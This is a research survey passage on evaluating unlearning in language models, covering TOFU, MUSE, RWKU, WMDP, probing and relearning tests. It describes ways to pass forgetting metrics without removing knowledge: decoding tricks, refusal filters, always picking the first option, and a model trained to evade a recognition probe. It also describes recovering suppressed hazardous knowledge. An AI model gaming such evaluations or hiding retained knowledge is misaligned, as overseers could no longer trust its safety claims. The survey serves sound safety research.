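Jang and colleagues use two measures to decide whether a model recalls a passage no better than unseen text. To compute extraction likelihood, they give the model the opening of the passage and let it continue. They record the share of ten-token runs in the continuation that also occur in the rest of the real passage, then average this share over openings of different lengths. Memorisation accuracy is the share of the passage's tokens that the model predicts correctly.

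A passage counts as forgotten when its extraction likelihood and memorisation accuracy are no higher than the averages for 10,000 passages that were not in the training data. For the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, these thresholds are 5.68% for extraction likelihood and 33.27% for memorisation accuracy. The accuracy threshold is high because much of any text is predictable. Gradient ascent on 32 passages at once lowered their extraction likelihood from 67.6% to 1.9% and their memorisation accuracy from 92.2% to 30.4%, so they counted as forgotten.

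A single threshold does not suit every passage. Suppose a model would predict 60% of the tokens in a software licence it had never seen, because licences are so alike. To get below 33%, the developer would have to make the model worse at licences in general. Suppose also that a model that had never seen a list of bank account numbers would predict only 10% of it. A model that predicts 30% would pass, although it has clearly memorised some of the list. Jang and colleagues also apply the thresholds to the average of a batch, so one memorised passage can go unnoticed among 31 forgotten ones.

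A developer can meet the thresholds without changing the model. Jang and colleagues compared gradient ascent with a decoding method that leaves the parameters unchanged and blends the model's output scores with a uniform distribution over all tokens. With enough blending, the model's extraction likelihood fell to 0.0% and its memorisation accuracy to 21.4%, though its dialogue score also fell from 11.5 to 7.1. Meeting the thresholds therefore certifies only that the model does not recite the passage when run in a particular way.

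### TOFU and the retrained model

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, built a test that uses a retrained model as the reference. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, and fine-tuned existing models on all 4,000 pairs. Because the authors are invented, the facts about them appear only in the fine-tuning data, not in the pretraining data. A developer can therefore produce the reference model by repeating only the fine-tuning, without the 2, 10 or 20 authors chosen for removal.

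The next step is to measure how strongly a model prefers the truth. For each question $q$ in the forget set, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase $c$ of the correct answer and five wrong answers, $w_1$ to $w_5$, in a similar form. If the question were where Ilse Varn was born, $c$ might be "Varn's birthplace is Riga" and one wrong answer "Varn's birthplace is Tallinn". The truth ratio is

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(w_i \mid q)^{1/|w_i|}}{P(c \mid q)^{1/|c|}}$$

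where $|c|$ is the number of tokens in $c$. The exponents stop long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. If the adjusted probability is 0.8 for the correct answer and averages 0.2 for the wrong ones, the ratio is 0.25. A model that cannot tell them apart has a ratio near 1. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording it was trained on.

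They then calculate the ratio for every question in the forget set with both the unlearned and the retrained model, and compare the two collections of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 30% of the retrained model's ratios and 45% of the unlearned model's are below 0.5, and no other cut-off gives a larger difference, the gap is 0.15. The test converts the gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality, and a high value counts as success. When Maini and colleagues compared a retrained Llama model with one trained on all the authors, the p-value was about $2 \times 10^{-19}$, so the test easily detects a model that has forgotten nothing.

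TOFU does not use absolute scores because two models retrained with different random seeds can give the forgotten answers different probabilities, although neither has seen them. The formal definition of data unlearning compares distributions for the same reason. But those are distributions of models over many training runs, whereas TOFU compares ratios across questions for only two models, one unlearned and one retrained. A high forget quality therefore does not establish a value for $\epsilon$ or $\delta$.

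A high p-value also means only that the test detected no clear difference, and differences are harder to detect with less data. With 20 authors there are 400 questions, and a gap of 0.15 gives a p-value of about 0.0002, which clearly fails at the usual threshold of 0.05. With two authors there are 40 questions, and the same gap gives about 0.77. The test also doesn't match ratios by question, so a model that still answered correctly about Varn's birthplace could pass if it did worse than the retrained model on another question.

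Maini and colleagues measure damage by taking the harmonic mean of nine scores for the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. This mean drops sharply if any one score is poor. With eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.80 but the harmonic mean is 0.08.

Later papers have changed these formulas but kept their names. *TULIP* (2026) calculates model utility as an average of word-overlap scores. *Replay What Matters* (2026) uses the geometric mean of the wrong answers' probabilities in the truth ratio. This makes a large difference when one wrong answer is much more likely than the others. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.1, one wrong answer 0.5 and the other four 0.01 each, the original formula gives a truth ratio of 1.08 and the new one gives 0.22. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formulas.

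### When the score depends on the chosen answers

Forget quality depends on six fixed answers to each question, and a model can change its probabilities for those six without losing the information. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to try to remove information about two TOFU authors from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They report forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is the best possible score. The score improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still gave the same answers, word for word, to questions about those two authors.

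A score of −5.03 is a p-value of about 0.00001, so the model failed at the 0.05 threshold. The improvement could be mistaken for progress. When Cho and colleagues replaced the paraphrased answers with the original ones, they got −31.05. Forty questions cannot produce a p-value that small, so the exact figure is doubtful, but the recited answers confirm that the model had forgotten very little.

The opposite error also occurs, when a model scores well on forgetting but behaves unlike one retrained without the data. A method called inverted hinge loss removed 20 authors from a model with nearly the best possible forget quality and kept the model's utility. But when asked what one author's father did for a living, the model repeated the word "the". Three retrained models, which differed only in their random seeds, gave plausible guesses, such as dermatologist or photographer, and mostly favoured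 the same ones. All five unlearning methods that Cho and colleagues tested made these guesses very improbable.

Their alternative, FADE, does not use fixed answers. It samples 100 answers to each question from the retrained model and 100 from the unlearned one, then compares the probabilities that the two models give them:

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r}\left[\log\frac{p_r(x)}{p_u(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_u}\left[\log\frac{p_u(x)}{p_r(x)}\right]$$

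Here $p_r$ and $p_u$ are the probabilities under the retrained and unlearned models, and $x$ is a sampled answer. Two models retrained with different seeds do not match exactly, so the difference between them serves as a baseline. None of the five methods came close to this baseline, and gradient ascent moved further from it as unlearning continued.

FADE depends partly on logarithms, which give near-zero probabilities a large effect on the distance. In the earlier example, the retrained model gives Riga a probability of 0.40 and three other cities 0.20 each. The original model, with Riga at 0.94, has a FADE of about 1.7. If unlearning reduces Riga to $10^{-10}$ and divides the rest equally, the model moves further from the retrained one by FADE, which rises to about 9, but closer by total variation distance, which falls from 0.54 to 0.40. Cho and colleagues' main finding does not depend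 on the choice of measure, because a model that repeats "the" is far from the retrained model by any sensible measure.

### MUSE and scores that are too low

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, replaced invented authors with BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. They fine-tuned one model on the forget and retain sets together and another on the retain set alone, which serves as the retrained model. They then test six things:

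- Verbatim memorisation is how closely the model's continuation of a forget text matches the real one.
- Knowledge memorisation is how closely its answers to questions about the forget texts match the correct answers.
- Privacy leakage is how easily someone can tell that the forget texts were in the training data.
- Utility preservation is how well the model answers questions about the retain set.
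- Scalability is how performance changes as the forget set grows.
- Sustainability is how performance changes over successive requests.

The scores for the first two criteria and for utility use ROUGE, a measure of shared wording, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of the results for the news articles are shown below. They date from 2024, so they are more useful for showing how the criteria work than for judging current methods.

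| Model | Verbatim | Knowledge | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |

The retrained model never saw the forget articles but still scores well above zero, because it can guess some of the wording and answers. Yoon and colleagues likewise argue that a lower score is not always better, because a model that refuses every question can score close to zero on ROUGE while behaving nothing like a retrained one. Lee and colleagues agree in principle that an unlearned model should score about the same as a retrained one on any measure. But for verbatim and knowledge memorisation they accept any score no higher than the retrained model's, so gradient ascent passes both tests even though the model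 it produces no longer works.

Whether a very low score is a fault depends on the request. A novelist who objects to a model reciting her book has no reason to want some recitation left. If the low score revealed that the book had been in the training data, that would be a separate concern, which the third criterion covers.

To measure privacy leakage, Lee and colleagues score how familiar each text seems to the model, using the probabilities of its least likely tokens. They then calculate the AUC, which in this case is the chance that a random forget text seems less familiar than a random unseen text from the same source. For a retrained model this should be about 0.5. Privacy leakage is

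$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

With a retrained AUC of 0.5, an unlearned AUC of 0.25 gives a score of −50%, because the forget texts still seem too familiar. An AUC of 0.75 gives +50%, because they seem suspiciously unfamiliar. Only scores between −5% and 5% pass, so this is the only criterion that penalises forgetting too much as well as too little. Gradient ascent missed that range by 0.2 percentage points, so it came very close to satisfying everything Lee and colleagues think a data owner would want, even though its utility score shows that the resulting model is useless.

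A leakage of zero doesn't guarantee that an attacker can't identify the forget texts, because the AUC is an average over pairs of texts. If half the forget texts seemed more familiar than every unseen text and the other half less familiar than every unseen text, the AUC would be 0.5, although an attacker could identify all of them. *EvoMU* (2026) also warns that the measure can vary considerably with the sample of texts, which makes it hard to judge how much better one recent method is than another when both are near the limit. *GROM* (2026), for example, reports −3.80% on the news articles for its own method, which is narrowly within the limit. The same paper's figures of over 100% for NPO and for gradient ascent with retain training are too large for sampling noise to matter.

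A filter that refuses only questions about the forget texts would pass the two memorisation tests without harming utility. It would fail the privacy test if the tester could read the model's probabilities, because the filter does not change them.

The tests for scalability and sustainability set no passing threshold. Lee and colleagues plot utility as the forget set grows from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and over four successive unlearning requests. They do not check whether a text removed by the first request has come back after the fourth.

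### RWKU and absolute scores

TOFU and MUSE can use a retrained model for comparison because their facts enter during a short fine-tuning run. For facts learned in pretraining, nobody is likely to repeat the training just for a test. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, therefore restate the goal as a model that no longer memorises the forget set and keeps everything else. This is a different definition because a retrained model no longer determines how low a score should go.

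*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests this kind of unlearning on 200 famous people with 13,131 probes: 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 questions and 6,984 adversarial prompts. The adversarial prompts include role play, questions in other languages and questions that give the answer and ask for the person. Another 11,379 probes cover related people and things that the model should still know. Jin and colleagues kept a probe only if an 8-billion-parameter Llama model could answer it, so a wrong answer from that model after unlearning reflects a change. A developer using another model has to repeat this check.

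The score is ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the output in the right order. Lower is better for the 200 people, and higher is better for their neighbours. This score can overstate or understate disclosure. If the correct answer is "Riga", the reply "I cannot confirm that she was born in Riga" gets full recall, while "the capital of Latvia" gets none. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) found similar failures on TOFU, where models with low scores sometimes gave the sensitive information in other words. The paper instead uses as a judge another language model, which can recognise a rephrased answer.

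A model could do well on RWKU without losing any knowledge by refusing every question about the 200 people, as long as it still answered questions about their neighbours. Jin and colleagues' results come close to showing this, since one of the three methods that performed relatively well works entirely through the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The adversarial prompts make this strategy harder, and both they and the fill-in-the-blank prompts drew out more supposedly forgotten facts than ordinary questions did. But *Learning What to Forget* (2026) describes the neighbour probes as including only fill-in-the-blank prompts and questions, so a model that refused every role-play prompt would improve its forgetting score without lowering its neighbour score.

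RWKU also has a test of familiarity, which can contradict the one in MUSE. Jin and colleagues want the loss on texts about the forgotten people to be significantly higher than on unrelated texts from the training data, and they set no upper limit. Under MUSE, an abnormally high loss counts as a leak, so raising the loss further could improve a model's RWKU result while worsening its MUSE result.

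All these probes also cover only the wording and facts that the benchmark's designers thought of. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) generated new sentences related to a forget set and applied seven existing metrics to them. In one of its main tests, on a model unlearned with RMU, the scores nearly always showed less forgetting on the new sentences than on the forget set.

### WMDP and the level of chance

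The WMDP benchmark by Li and colleagues consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology (1,273), computer security (1,987) and chemistry (408). Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The benchmark doesn't use a retrained model or the wording of an answer. As *ICCU* (2026) explains, developers can apply it directly to an ordinary pretrained model, because such a model has already learned much of the material.

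Chance accuracy is a convenient target because calculating it doesn't require a second model. Random guessing would usually score between about 22.6% and 27.4% on the biology questions. The range for the chemistry questions is wider, about 21% to 29%, because there are fewer of them. A score well below these ranges would be a bad sign, because a model can consistently avoid the right answers only if it can recognise them.

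A model trained without any papers on dangerous pathogens might well score above chance (25%), for instance by ruling out implausible options. If it would score 40%, a target of 25% is too strict. Nobody knows the right figure for WMDP, since no list of documents defines what the model should forget.

Models still score above chance after unlearning with recent methods. In their 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues report results for ReGLU, which restricts unlearning to a small set of parameter changes. After ReGLU, the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model had a mean accuracy of 35.1% on the biology and computer security questions and kept at least 95% of its MMLU score. If the model knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, 35.1% would mean that it still knew about 13% of the answers.

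The simplest way to pass is to choose the first option every time, which scores about 25% if the correct answers are evenly spread over the four positions. A low MMLU score would reveal this, since MMLU is also multiple-choice, but it would not reveal a filter that scrambles only the answers to hazardous questions. Even if the model uses neither method, a score near chance shows only that it does not pick the right option in this format. It might still be able to explain the same material in its own words, and Xu and colleagues note that the benchmark measures question answering rather than harmful action.

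### Thresholds declared beforehand

When methods are judged on several scores, the way those scores are combined can determine which method wins. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) compared methods on TOFU under matched conditions and combined memorisation, privacy and utility into one score. Xu and colleagues point out that gradient ascent with retain training ranked below other methods because of its poor privacy score, but moved ahead when privacy was left out. *OpenUnlearning* also tested whether each of 12 metrics could distinguish models known to have the target knowledge from models known to lack it. Few benchmarks had checked this for their own scores.

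Xu and colleagues propose a rule that avoids a combined score. A model or system passes only if

$$V_{p,a,h} \le \epsilon_p, \qquad Q_h \ge \eta, \qquad D_h \le \kappa$$

$V$ is the target's remaining influence, $Q$ is how well the system performs the tasks it should retain, and $D$ is how much its behaviour has changed outside the target. $p$ is a path by which the information could come out, $a$ is a condition such as ordinary questioning or a particular attack, and $h$ is the time since unlearning. The developer must declare the thresholds $\epsilon_p$, $\eta$ and $\kappa$ before judging the result, and every inequality must hold for every path, condition and time in the test plan.

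Suppose the developer's chatbot also has a search index and a store of past answers. Varn's birthplace could then come from the model, the index or the stored answers. If the developer tests each of these three paths with ordinary and adversarial questions, immediately and again after the next round of fine-tuning, the tests produce 12 measurements of remaining influence. If one measurement for the stored answers is 0.6 and the other 11 are zero, the average is only 0.05. That average would pass a threshold of 0.1, but the system fails under Xu and colleagues' rule.

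They sort the evidence for a claim of removal into six kinds:

- Efficacy is how far the target's influence has fallen.
- Specificity is whether information outside the target has stayed the same.
- Utility is whether the system still performs its other tasks well.
- Robustness is whether removal holds up against attempts to recover the target.
- Persistence is whether it still holds after later updates and use.
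- Completeness is whether the tests cover every component and path that the request includes.

They applied this list to existing benchmarks and found no test of persistence in TOFU or MUSE and no real test of completeness in TOFU, MUSE or WMDP. Those benchmarks test a single model, usually once, so a good result cannot show that a chatbot with a search index has stopped giving out Varn's birthplace. It also cannot rule out that the model itself still holds the information. Checking for that usually requires examining the model's internals or trying to retrain it.

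The rule is so strict that it gives developers a reason to test less. If each of the 12 measurements had an independent 5% chance of failing by accident, a system that had truly removed the target would fail the whole test 46% of the time. With two measurements, it would fail about 10% of the time. Xu and colleagues partly guard against this by treating a missing test as a gap in the claim and by not allowing a developer to drop a failed component from the request. They also ask for two coverage figures, one for testing and one for passing, which include only known paths. If the developer knows of five equally important paths, tests four and passes three, the figures are 80% and 60%.

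The rule also doesn't specify how to measure $V$, and so which definition of unlearning to apply. If $V$ is the probability of "Riga" and the threshold is 0.05, the retrained model fails because it gives Riga 0.40. If $V$ is instead the distance from the retrained model, that model passes with a distance of zero, and the chatbot can pass while still naming Varn's birthplace.

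## Removed or hidden: definitions that look inside the model

Unlearning can remove information from a model or only suppress it, so that the information is still in the model but no longer appears in the output. A model with Ilse Varn's birthplace removed and one with it suppressed can give identical answers to every question in a test, so researchers have proposed stricter definitions to tell them apart. Depending on the definition, the tester may read the model's internal states, train the model further, or only give it new inputs.

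### Unrecoverable from the activations

The last layer of a language model passes its activations to a decoder, a matrix that turns them into a logit for every token. Output tests measure only the result of this step. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (not the 2025 paper with the same main title), Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) say that after true unlearning, the target should be unrecoverable from the activations as well as from the output.

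They express this using mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which is how much learning $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. Suppose four cities are equally likely to be Varn's birthplace. The mutual information is log 4, or about 1.39, if the activations always reveal the right city, and zero if they provide no information about it.

Information can be present in the activations and absent from the output because the decoder may be insensitive to some directions. Logits of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 5 and 4, since only the difference between them counts. If moving the activations along a direction $v$ raises every logit by the same amount, the output stays the same however far they move, and a model could store an answer along $v$ without ever showing it. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues call $v$ an $\varepsilon$-insensitive direction of the decoder matrix $W$ if

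$$\min_m \lVert Wv - m\mathbf{1} \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones and the double bars pick out the largest entry. Apart from a shift $m$ that all tokens share, one unit of movement along $v$ then changes no logit by more than $\varepsilon$.

Let $S$ be the sensitive answer, $C$ the text so far, $R$ the activations and $Z$ the token that the model produces. For each possible answer, let $\mu_S$ be the average position of the activations along $v$, and let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the random variation around that average. The paper's main theorem gives two bounds:

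$$I(S;R) \ge \frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

$$I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

$N(\mu_S)$ is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance if $\mu_S$ has a normal distribution. The quantity in the second line is the information the output adds for someone who already has the text $C$. If $\mu_S$ is normal with variance 3 and $\tau^2$ is 1, the activations carry at least 0.69 nats (one bit) of information about the answer. The output adds at most 0.03 nats if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and nothing if $\varepsilon$ is 0. The first bound depends on the layers before the decoder and the second on the decoder, so training can eliminate the leak in the output without lowering the first bound.

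The theorem proves that suppression without removal is possible, but not that any real method works this way. It also assumes that the variation around $\mu_S$ is independent of the text, although a language model computes the same activations every time it reads the same text. And if $\mu_S$ takes only four values, one for each city, its entropy power is zero and so is the lower bound.

A more basic difficulty is that activations encode the question. Someone with a list of writers' birthplaces can look up the answer once the activations reveal that the question is about Varn. The activations can therefore have high mutual information with "Riga" even in a model that has never read about her. Under a literal reading of the definition, that model would fail too, so in practice the result depends on who decodes the activations and what they already know.

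In their experiments, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues decode activations with a probe, a small model that learns to read information from them. For each layer of an unlearned model, they train a new probe on 80% of the questions and answers in the forget set and test it on the other 20%. On TOFU, nearly every method left more of the target in the activations than in the output. One question about the MUSE news articles had the answer 2005. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a probe three layers before the end produced 2005.

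Their most surprising result is that the new probes recovered considerably more knowledge of hazardous biology from the RMU model than from the SimNPO and NPO models. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the methods compared, at 31.2%, against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. Li and colleagues had also found little when they checked RMU's activations with linear probes, but those only choose among the listed options, while the new probes write out a full answer.

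Some of this recovery may come from the probe's own training. With a random split of TOFU, the probe's training set would include about 16 of the 20 answers about each author, and those may hold clues to the rest. Probing a retrained model the same way would show how much can be recovered from such clues alone.

The paper also turns the definition into a training objective, PARS, which adds a penalty for whatever the best available probe can recover:

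$$\min_\theta \; L_f(\theta) + \alpha L_r(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{n} L_p(\theta, \phi^*)$$

$L_p$ is the total loss of the best probes $\phi^*$ over $n$ chosen layers, and the minus sign means training increases this loss to make the probes fail. On TOFU, PARS reduced the share of questions the model answered correctly from 26.7% to 13.0%, while NPO reduced it to 18.6%. But when the tester drew 64 answers to each question instead of one, leakage was still 73.7 for PARS, compared with 84.3 for the original model. Leakage for RMU was 96.7, higher than before unlearning.

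### Two features on one axis

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies removal and suppression in a network small enough to trace completely. The network compresses 16 features into four numbers, then reconstructs the features from them. The features therefore have to share those numbers, and in one set of networks two features, A and B, lie in opposite directions along the same axis.

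The aim is to make the network stop outputting B while still outputting A. Deleting the axis removes both and raises the error on A from 0.020 to 0.046. Training the output for B towards zero removes B from the output without changing the error on A.

Samanta and colleagues then restored a single number in the suppressed network, the constant that it adds before deciding whether to report B. They measured how often an input containing B scored higher than one without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Averaged over 100 networks, this rose from 0.505 to 0.815. The information had been just below the threshold for appearing in the output. (This part of the result is partly built in, because they had frozen the layer that stores B.)

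When they let that layer change as well, restoring the constant no longer helped, and the score of a simple probe on the four numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511. That score suggested the network had forgotten B, but more flexible probes could still detect it. A failed probe therefore shows only that this kind of probe can't detect the information, although a successful one is good evidence that it remains.

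### Inside the WMDP-cyber models

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked for the same distinction in public models to which other researchers had applied unlearning methods, using the computer security part of WMDP. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. They did this work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic.

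According to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), some of the models scored close to chance on the usual multiple-choice test. The researchers also compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the answers, without the option letters. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first for most of the questions the model could answer before unlearning.

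These models suppressed answers in two main ways. In some, text about computer security acted as a trigger that disrupted the model's internal computation. The methods that looked best on the multiple-choice test were of this kind. With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and a method called TAR, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers and lose its lead shortly before the output. These methods strengthened a group of neurons that are active on all text, by a factor of between 3 and 50 for most methods and by several hundred for TAR. (A neuron here is a unit that adds some amount of one fixed vector to the activations.)

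The researchers tested this account by reversing the changes. Unlearning with K-FADE, or with RMU's predecessor CUT, had shifted the activations on security questions in a common direction. Removing that shift raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In some other models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

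This is stronger evidence than a probe's success, because no new decoder had to learn the answers, so the knowledge must have come from the model. The other nine models may still contain the knowledge, suppressed in ways that this test does not detect. The proper zero point is probably a little above 25%, as it is for multiple-choice accuracy.

A companion study suggests why removal is hard. For 15 of 18 test facts, the researchers had to disable between 44 and 273 neurons to delete each one. When they intervened on the neurons involved in recalling that García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead, an answer similar to the plausible guesses of TOFU's retrained models. But the same neuron can help recall several facts. One helped a model recall both the name of a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and the author of the Gospel of John. Deleting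 that neuron to remove the first fact would affect the second, much as deleting the shared axis damaged feature A in the small network.

### Facts that return after training on other facts

A tester can check for hidden knowledge by fine-tuning the model, without understanding its activations. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) summarises a series of studies as showing that current unlearning methods fail after just a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Such results are hard to interpret if the tester trains the model on the same fact it was meant to unlearn. If a model answers "Riga" after being trained again on "Varn was born in Riga", it may have recovered the fact or simply relearned it from scratch.

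Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that distinguishes removed knowledge from hidden knowledge. They give an attacker some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to remove. The attacker uses these to try to recover other facts of the same kind, which nobody could guess from the ones given.

Suppose 100 writers have asked the developer to remove their birthplaces. The tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on 80 of the birthplaces, then asks it for the other 20, including Varn's. The 80 birthplaces give no information about the other 20, so if the model's accuracy on those 20 rises well above guessing, the extra correct answers must already have been in its parameters, and the fine-tuning only made them accessible again.

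凤凰网 reports that accuracy on the facts the attacker did not have returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. A model that originally answered 75% of the questions correctly would then answer 66%. With four options per question, guessing alone would score 25%, a third of the original accuracy, so the share of knowledge recovered is somewhat lower than 88%, though still large.

By this test's definition, removal has succeeded if training on some of the target facts does not bring back other, independent ones. Its advantage over other relearning tests is that more computation cannot produce a fact that is in neither the model nor the training examples. However, the tester has to make sure the facts are independent. If two of the 100 writers were twins, one's birthplace would reveal the other's. The test also needs many similar target facts. If Varn is the only person who has asked for removal,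 there are no other target birthplaces to train on, though a developer could unlearn other writers' birthplaces as well, just to test the method.

Like a probe, the test can show that information remains but not that it has been removed. If the attacker recovers nothing, the information may be gone, or the attacker may have trained badly.

PARS did better than other methods on an ordinary relearning test, but the target still partly returned. On the MUSE news articles, PARS reduced verbatim recall from 56.3 to 0.9. After fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set, recall rose to 26.8, compared with 41.5 for NPO.

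### Recovery without changing the parameters

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, distinguishes concealed from erased knowledge differently. Knowledge is concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back while the parameters stay the same. Otherwise, Dingeto counts it as erased, while accepting that light fine-tuning might still restore some of it.

He then asks whether a model's activations differ between the two cases. Using multiple-choice questions that the model can answer, he subtracts the average activation at the wrong options from the activation at the right one, then averages these differences to get a direction. On a new question, the method takes the option furthest along this direction as the one the model recognises, whatever the model answers. On questions that the models didn't know, the method picked the right option between 28% and 40%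 of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

Dingeto applied the method to several versions of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. One version answered properly only after a password, and the method found the right option for 93% of the concealed answers. The figure was 90% for a version with circuit breakers, a defence that interferes with a model's activations on harmful requests. After unlearning with RMU, recognition on hazardous questions fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never been able to answer. NPO similarly reduced recognition on biology questions from 85% to 38% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

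When Dingeto unlearned only computer security, recognition also fell in other subjects, from 91% to 68% in biology and from 76% to 51% in chemistry. He also shows that the method can miss retained knowledge. He trained a model to evade it, and recognition fell to the level for unknown questions even though the model kept its knowledge.

Whether a model meets this definition depends on how hard someone looks for a prompt. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) searched more thoroughly than most. They used NPO, SimNPO, RMU and the method of Mekala and colleagues to unlearn two TOFU authors from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Several of the resulting models had a forget quality above 0.91, close to the maximum of 1, so the usual test could not distinguish them from a retrained model.

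A second language model then wrote adversarial versions of the 40 questions about those authors, in eight styles, and revised the ones that failed. A judge model scored how much of the correct answer each response revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. Depending on the method, between 72.8% and 84.3% of the responses leaked, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. By Dingeto's criterion, NPO and RMU had therefore concealed the facts about these authors rather than erased them.

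The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. A threshold of 0.2 counts fairly small leaks, and Gupta and colleagues agreed with the judge on seven of the ten responses they checked by hand. Some styles, such as multiple choice, also put the possible answers in the question, so a retrained model would sometimes pick the right one. Testing a retrained model would show how often. Forget quality is also a weak test with only two authors. But lucky guessing is unlikely to explain leak rates so close to those of the model before unlearning.

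### One model, several verdicts

Researchers have applied several of these tests to the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model after RMU had targeted hazardous biology. The table compares what they found.

| Test | Result after RMU | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 31.2%, near chance | Mostly forgotten |
| Dingeto's recognition of the right option | Fell from 91% to 46% | Mostly erased |
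| Probe that writes out answers | Recovered more than from NPO or SimNPO | Hidden |

All three results can be correct. RMU scrambles the activations so that the model no longer favours the right option. A fixed direction that depends on the difference between right and wrong options then detects little, but a probe trained on the scrambled activations can learn how RMU scrambled them.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024) supports this explanation. It describes RMU as flooding the model's activations with "junk" when the text is hazardous. Clearing the junk mostly restores the model's coherence and recovers a significant part of the hazardous knowledge, but not all of it. RMU may therefore suppress much of the knowledge and remove a little, so a single label for the whole model would obscure this mix.

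The same result exposes a gap in Dingeto's criterion. Clearing the junk changes the model's activations at run time but not its parameters, and it isn't a prompt, a password or a trigger. If it counts as recovery without a weight change, RMU conceals the knowledge. If only inputs count, the classification depends on whether anyone has found a prompt that recovers the knowledge from this particular model.

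RMU resists relearning poorly. In a TOFU experiment by Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, RMU reduced the share of correct answers from 26.7% to 17.4%, but fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set brought it back to 26.4%.

These definitions can also give a different result from the definition of data unlearning. A model retrained without Varn's three posts meets that definition exactly, but it may fail the stricter ones, because a probe or a question about the prize might still reveal Riga. A model with random parameters would pass all the stricter definitions, so each needs a separate requirement about what the model must keep.

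### Models that never learned the target

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* argues that language models are not organised in a way that lets anyone remove a capability after training. The alternative is to prevent the model from learning it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models resisted fine-tuning on as many as 300 million tokens about such threats, far more than it takes to undo ordinary unlearning. They could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, because filtering removes what a model would have memorised, but the remaining training data still teaches it to read and reason about a document.

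Filtering also affects every user, including vaccine researchers with good reason to ask about pathogens. GRAM, a joint project of Anthropic and AE Studio, is meant to keep dual-use knowledge in modules that a developer can remove, so that one training run can serve both users who need that knowledge and users who don't. AE Studio's *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic* explains that the project uses removable modules because a model can't learn biology without some contact with virology, and because teaching it to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge inside.

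GRAM is at an early stage. Anthropic has not tested it at the scale of the largest models or applied it to its own Claude models, and has measured its effect only through next-token prediction. Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither GRAM nor filtering can separate them cleanly.

A model can retain an unwanted ability even after being trained to match the outputs of a model that never learned it, which seems to be the ideal teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce Lee and colleagues (2025) took a model with an unwanted ability and trained it to imitate the outputs of one that had never acquired it. The model's behaviour changed drastically, but a little fine-tuning brought the ability back.

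This is a problem for any test that compares the outputs of an unlearned model with those of a retrained one, as TOFU and MUSE do. The unlearned model can match the retrained model on every benchmark question, yet the knowledge can still be much easier to restore in it. Such a model would not meet the formal definition of data unlearning, which compares parameters, even if its outputs matched perfectly.

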